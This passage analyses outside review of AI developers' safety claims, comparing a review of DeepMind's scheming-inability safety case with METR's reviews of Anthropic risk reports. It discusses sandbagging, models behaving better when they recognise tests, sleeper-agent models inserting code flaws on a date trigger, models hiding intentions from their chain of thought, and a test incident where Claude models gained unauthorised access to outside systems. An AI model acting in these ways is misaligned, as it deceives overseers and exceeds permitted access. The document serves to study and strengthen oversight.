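METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review. Readers cannot check redacted evidence, but METR had the right to tell them whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

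### Who has to answer the findings?

When a red team reports to a leader, the leader has to decide what to do. An external reviewer reports to both the company and the public, and only the company can fix the problems. Publication puts pressure on the company to respond, but most of that pressure will probably focus on the main conclusion about whether the risk is low. The company can easily ignore less prominent recommendations, such as one about record keeping.

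Anthropic asks reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk, but its policy does not require the company to reply. By contrast, when employees report a breach of the policy, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, document its findings and update the board every quarter. In its risk reports, Anthropic must explain noteworthy changes to its safeguards and any goals it missed. A recommendation it accepted might therefore appear there, but the company could reject one without mentioning it.

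Anthropic has sometimes replied to reviews without being obliged to. After two reviews of a pilot report in 2025, it wrote that its report team largely agreed with them and listed some possible improvements in an appendix. That reply was sincere enough, but it did not record a decision on each finding. The TSA's 2019 rules, which give every vulnerability an owner and a deadline, are a better model. An AI company could publish a similar list, withholding details of any security flaw it had not yet fixed. It could still reject a recommendation, as Zenko thinks a leader should be free to do, but it would have to give its reasons publicly.

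Lists of conditions written for AI vary in whether they cover acting on the results. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a framework for outside scrutiny called ASPIRE, which stands for access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. It overlaps with Zenko on access, independence and the temperament of the critic, but none of the six headings is about acting on the results. Feffer and colleagues include this in their questions for anyone planning an AI red team exercise. They ask who is in charge of each repair, how anyone will judge whether it works and what holds those people accountable. Neither list covers whether senior leaders want to hear the results.

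### Secrecy and disclosure

The Defense Science Board warned that leaders lose confidence in a red team that leaks. But a review meant to assure the public is of little use if nobody outside the company can read it.

There is a good case for secrecy. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. An engineer who expects to see her doubts in a published report may decide not to write them down. Publishing some details would also be dangerous. Anthropic redacted some passages from a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models because, it said, they would directly increase the risk of misuse. It removed others because they were commercially sensitive.

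The case for disclosure is that the public bears part of the risk and has no other way to check the company's claims. The FAA's red team kept its findings inside the government for years, and many of the weaknesses it found remained. Secrecy can also protect a careless reviewer, because nobody else can see how poor the work was. Commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason to hide a safety problem than the danger of helping an attacker, but the company usually decides whether either reason applies.

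Majumdar and colleagues propose borrowing coordinated disclosure from computer security. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form to everyone who can help fix them, and those who acted in good faith would have legal protection. In computer security, researchers commonly hold back the details until a repair is ready. This suits repairable flaws much better than a finding such as "the evidence does not support this safety claim", because people are relying on the claim in the meantime. It would be sensible to publish conclusions promptly and delay only the details that would help an attacker. The engineer would still have a reason to keep quiet, which is an argument for keeping some criticism inside the company as well.

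### Insiders and outsiders

Zenko prefers in-house teams, while external review is based on the assumption that a company's own staff are too compromised to vouch for it. Anthropic uses both. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger started in early 2024, looks for ways the company's safety methods and evaluations could fail.

In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk about an earlier version of the company's policy, the head of the stress-testing team called his team a "second line of defense". Other staff test the models and build the safeguards, and his team looks for holes in their work. Its criticism informed the final decisions of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the current policy, the reporting line for internal feedback on a risk report is short, but it runs through the same two executives, who approve the report and must pass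 the feedback on to the board and the trust.

The team also deliberately trains models to misbehave. In its "sleeper agents" research, it trained models to insert security flaws into code when the date appeared to be in the following year. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Such models can be used to test a safety case, because an argument is bad if it would also have led people to accept a sleeper agent as safe. The team's head added that these models could support the case for pausing if nobody learns to build a convincing safety case for very advanced AI. This work challenges the company's plans, which Majumdar and colleagues say AI firms neglect to do. Outsiders would struggle to do it on a company's own models without unusually deep access.

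Insiders can also beat outsiders at finding vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports meeting its October 2026 goal for internal testing. The goal was to find at least as many serious ways round its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. The result supports Zenko's preference, but only for this kind of work. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and a company that is excellent at finding vulnerabilities may still understate the overall risk.

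In-house and outside reviewers can help each other. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received the passages Anthropic had redacted, a draft of the in-house team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Such access gives outsiders some of the inside knowledge Zenko considers essential. It could also lead them to adopt the insiders' view of which problems matter, so reviewers would do well to write down their own concerns before reading the in-house draft.

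### Can a law replace a willing boss?

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and said it could not commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and he welcomed the move towards external review. He may be right about both, but Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and its board could also weaken the promise of external review after consulting the trust.

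An Illinois law known as SB 315 will take that choice away from large AI developers by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. A law can specify the parts of buy-in that can be written down, such as access to documents, a timetable and the auditor's right to publish. But it cannot make an executive explain what worries the company most, or make staff volunteer a document that the auditor does not know exists. The retailer in Ren and colleagues' study is an example of a firm that complied only because it had to.

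An auditor whose findings can lead to a fine will be under pressure to choose tests that are predictable and easy to defend in court, like the standard tests behind the FAA's fines. This is a reason to keep exploratory red teaming separate from the legal audit, so that staff can speak freely during the red teaming while the audit checks compliance.

An unwilling boss would otherwise allow no review, so even a limited audit is an improvement. The law could probably help most with follow-through, which depends less on goodwill than candour does. It could require a company to publish its decision on every finding. An annual audit would also let the next auditor check whether last year's fixes had worked.

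## Have published reviews of AI safety claims met the conditions?

Neither of two outside reviews published in 2026 met all of Zenko's conditions. In one, six people who had almost no contact with Google DeepMind examined a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other, METR examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with Anthropic's help.

### DeepMind's safety case

An AI model schemes when it pursues hidden aims against its developer's wishes. In May 2025, researchers at DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims were. They did not try to show that its aims were good, which is much harder.

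The argument has two parts. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in) and stealth on a par with the most skilled humans. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, according to DeepMind's tests. If both parts are right, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

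*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a review in which six reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each worked about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking safety arguments that draws on high-risk engineering. It breaks a safety case into claims about the system (such as "this model cannot cause severe harm"), arguments that explain why several narrower claims together support a broader one, and evidence (such as a test result) that supports the narrowest claims. Reviewers then check every step for defeaters, which are doubts that would overturn the step if they proved correct. The developer has to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The case succeeds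 when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

The reviewers raised many such doubts. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had said the case covered "internal deployment", but not whether that meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android. It had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model could not do the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak evidence that it lacked stealth or situational awareness in real use. They also worried about how long the case would stay valid. It relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but some of those abilities,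 such as planning well and understanding its situation, make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to add them.

Their most interesting objection is to DeepMind's claim that an AI under ordinary oversight would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that similar oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies. The reviewers looked for people who had done severe harm under ordinary oversight without stealth. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, well above the reviewers' threshold. The update went out through a trusted channel, and the usual checks missed the fault even though nobody was hiding it. If ordinary oversight can fail this badly, DeepMind has not shown that an AI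 would need exceptional stealth. The safety case then depends entirely on the model's lack of situational awareness, and the evidence for that was weak.

The reviewers' second example is less convincing because Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost the firm more than $460 million in 2012, less than half the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could also reply that CrowdStrike's failure was accidental and a scheming model's would be deliberate, but a saboteur could make the same change on purpose and call it a mistake. A better reply would be that Gemini cannot access a channel like CrowdStrike's. DeepMind would then have to say which systems the model can reach, and the safety case leaves that out.

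The reviewers had a lot of extra work because they had little contact with DeepMind. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers never learned whether it had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model or had published it as exploratory research. They brainstormed 14 possible purposes, though one answer from DeepMind would have settled the question. They then held the case to the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

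Barrett and colleagues credit Assurance 2.0 with revealing the problems. The method's contribution is hard to separate from the reviewers' own expertise, because they noticed many of the problems when they first read the case, a week after studying the method. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the paper.

They recommend that a developer tell reviewers which decision a safety case supports, define the harm it covers, describe the system and its surroundings, and share its own analysis of what could go wrong. Reviewers should work out the risks for themselves before they read that analysis. If some evidence must stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

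The paper acknowledges DeepMind's help but mentions no reply from the company to the findings. The reviewers finished about eleven months after DeepMind published the safety case, too late to influence the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### METR's review of Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report. A model is misaligned when its aims conflict with what its developer wants. Anthropic made eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that they are unlikely to have severe misalignment it does not know about, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

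Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

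METR's agreement is much weaker support for Anthropic's claim than it sounds. Anthropic's case includes several layers of protection, but METR relied mostly on one, which weakens as models become more capable. DeepMind's safety case has the same problem. METR's doubt about its own methods matters even more. Barrett and colleagues judge evidence by whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. If METR might well have reached the same verdict had the risk been higher, its agreement adds little support to Anthropic's claim.

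More access would only partly solve this. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to seize control.

METR's access was modest. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. A reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may still soften a draft before anyone asks, although nothing suggests that happened here.

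The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured, and could not have known it. By contrast, when METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March, it said the redacted material had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

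METR has relied on donations rather than fees from AI companies, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its critics worry more about personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

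METR's record partly supports both sides. It has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk claims since 2025 and agreed with the company's overall rating every time. The risk may have been low, or METR may be reluctant to disagree. But a reviewer that deferred to Anthropic probably would not have written some of what METR published over that period.

### Which criticisms led to changes?

The first of the five had the clearest effect. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement depended on. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them. Anthropic replied that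 its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

METR also wanted to check the accuracy of the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview in about two months, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. By the end, METR's list of significant issues had shrunk from six to three and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine, though some of the issues still listed were new.

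However, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 report, returns to this issue in a section on Anthropic exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

In early 2026, METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and made two main objections. The first, which METR had also raised in 2025, was that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better during them. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR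 thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. That would resemble the pressure on Zenko's lieutenant colonel, who earned his promotions by anticipating what his boss wanted.

Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Most of these concerned gaps in the reasoning that Anthropic could fill by explaining itself better. METR kept both main objections in its updated review, probably because answering them would have taken new experiments. Three weeks is very little time to run them, so the later reports are a fairer test.

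The survey problem appeared again in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR criticised the survey's size, wording and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The repeated problem does not show that Anthropic ignored the earlier criticism, because Anthropic had issued this report a day before METR sent its draft review of the Opus 4.6 report. But after assessing Anthropic's planned changes, METR still found in its updated review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

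By August, Anthropic was listing as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This openly acknowledges METR's oldest objection but does not resolve it. METR had also recommended in 2025 that Anthropic test its monitors, and the August report includes tests of the systems that monitor Claude's internal use.

METR had also advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of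 Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In its review of Opus 4.6, METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January case happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it at the time, so the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed. The case also shows that preparing for outside review can lead a company to examine its own records more closely.

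Anthropic's terms have changed since then. In March, METR said it wanted companies to give up the general veto over its reviews. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Akinai also writes that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. METR published its first results under the new arrangement in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

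This access came with tighter limits on what readers could check. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what was left out.

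OpenAI has also given outsiders deep access, and it expanded its internal monitoring of AI agents after a test that METR reported in October 2026.

### The two reviews compared

| Condition | Review of DeepMind's safety case | Review of Anthropic's misalignment section |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-in | Slight. DeepMind clarified one claim and could comment on a draft. The public record does not show whether its leaders took an interest. | Partial. Anthropic shared its internal report. The public record does not show what its leaders did with the review. |
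| Independence | High. DeepMind had no visible control over the review. The public record does not show who paid for it. | Mixed. Anthropic held a veto but did not use it. Some METR staff have social ties to AI companies. |
| Access | Published documents, plus the one clarification. | The internal risk report and nothing else. |
| Follow-through | The public record does not show a reply or a change. | The public record does not show a decision on each finding. |

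Like the Marine Corps red team at the kids' table, the reviewers of DeepMind's case could say what they liked, and anyone can check their objection about CrowdStrike against the published argument. But they spent months reconstructing what DeepMind already knew, and DeepMind had little reason to respond. METR had enough access to learn that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, but readers can't check that finding themselves, so METR's independence matters more. Reviewers can apparently find faults in an argument from outside, but they need access to check the facts behind it.

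Two reviews cannot establish this. They differed in the company, the model, the claim, the method and the reviewers, and DeepMind may never have meant its paper to support a release. METR's October review had less access than some of its earlier ones. Those earlier reviews make a slightly better comparison because the reviewer and the company stayed the same, although Anthropic's models and reports changed between reviews. METR got the 2025 report corrected by asking follow-up questions, which a review based on a single document does not allow. A proper test would give the same safety case to two similar teams, only one of which could question the company's staff, and compare what each team found and what the company then fixed.
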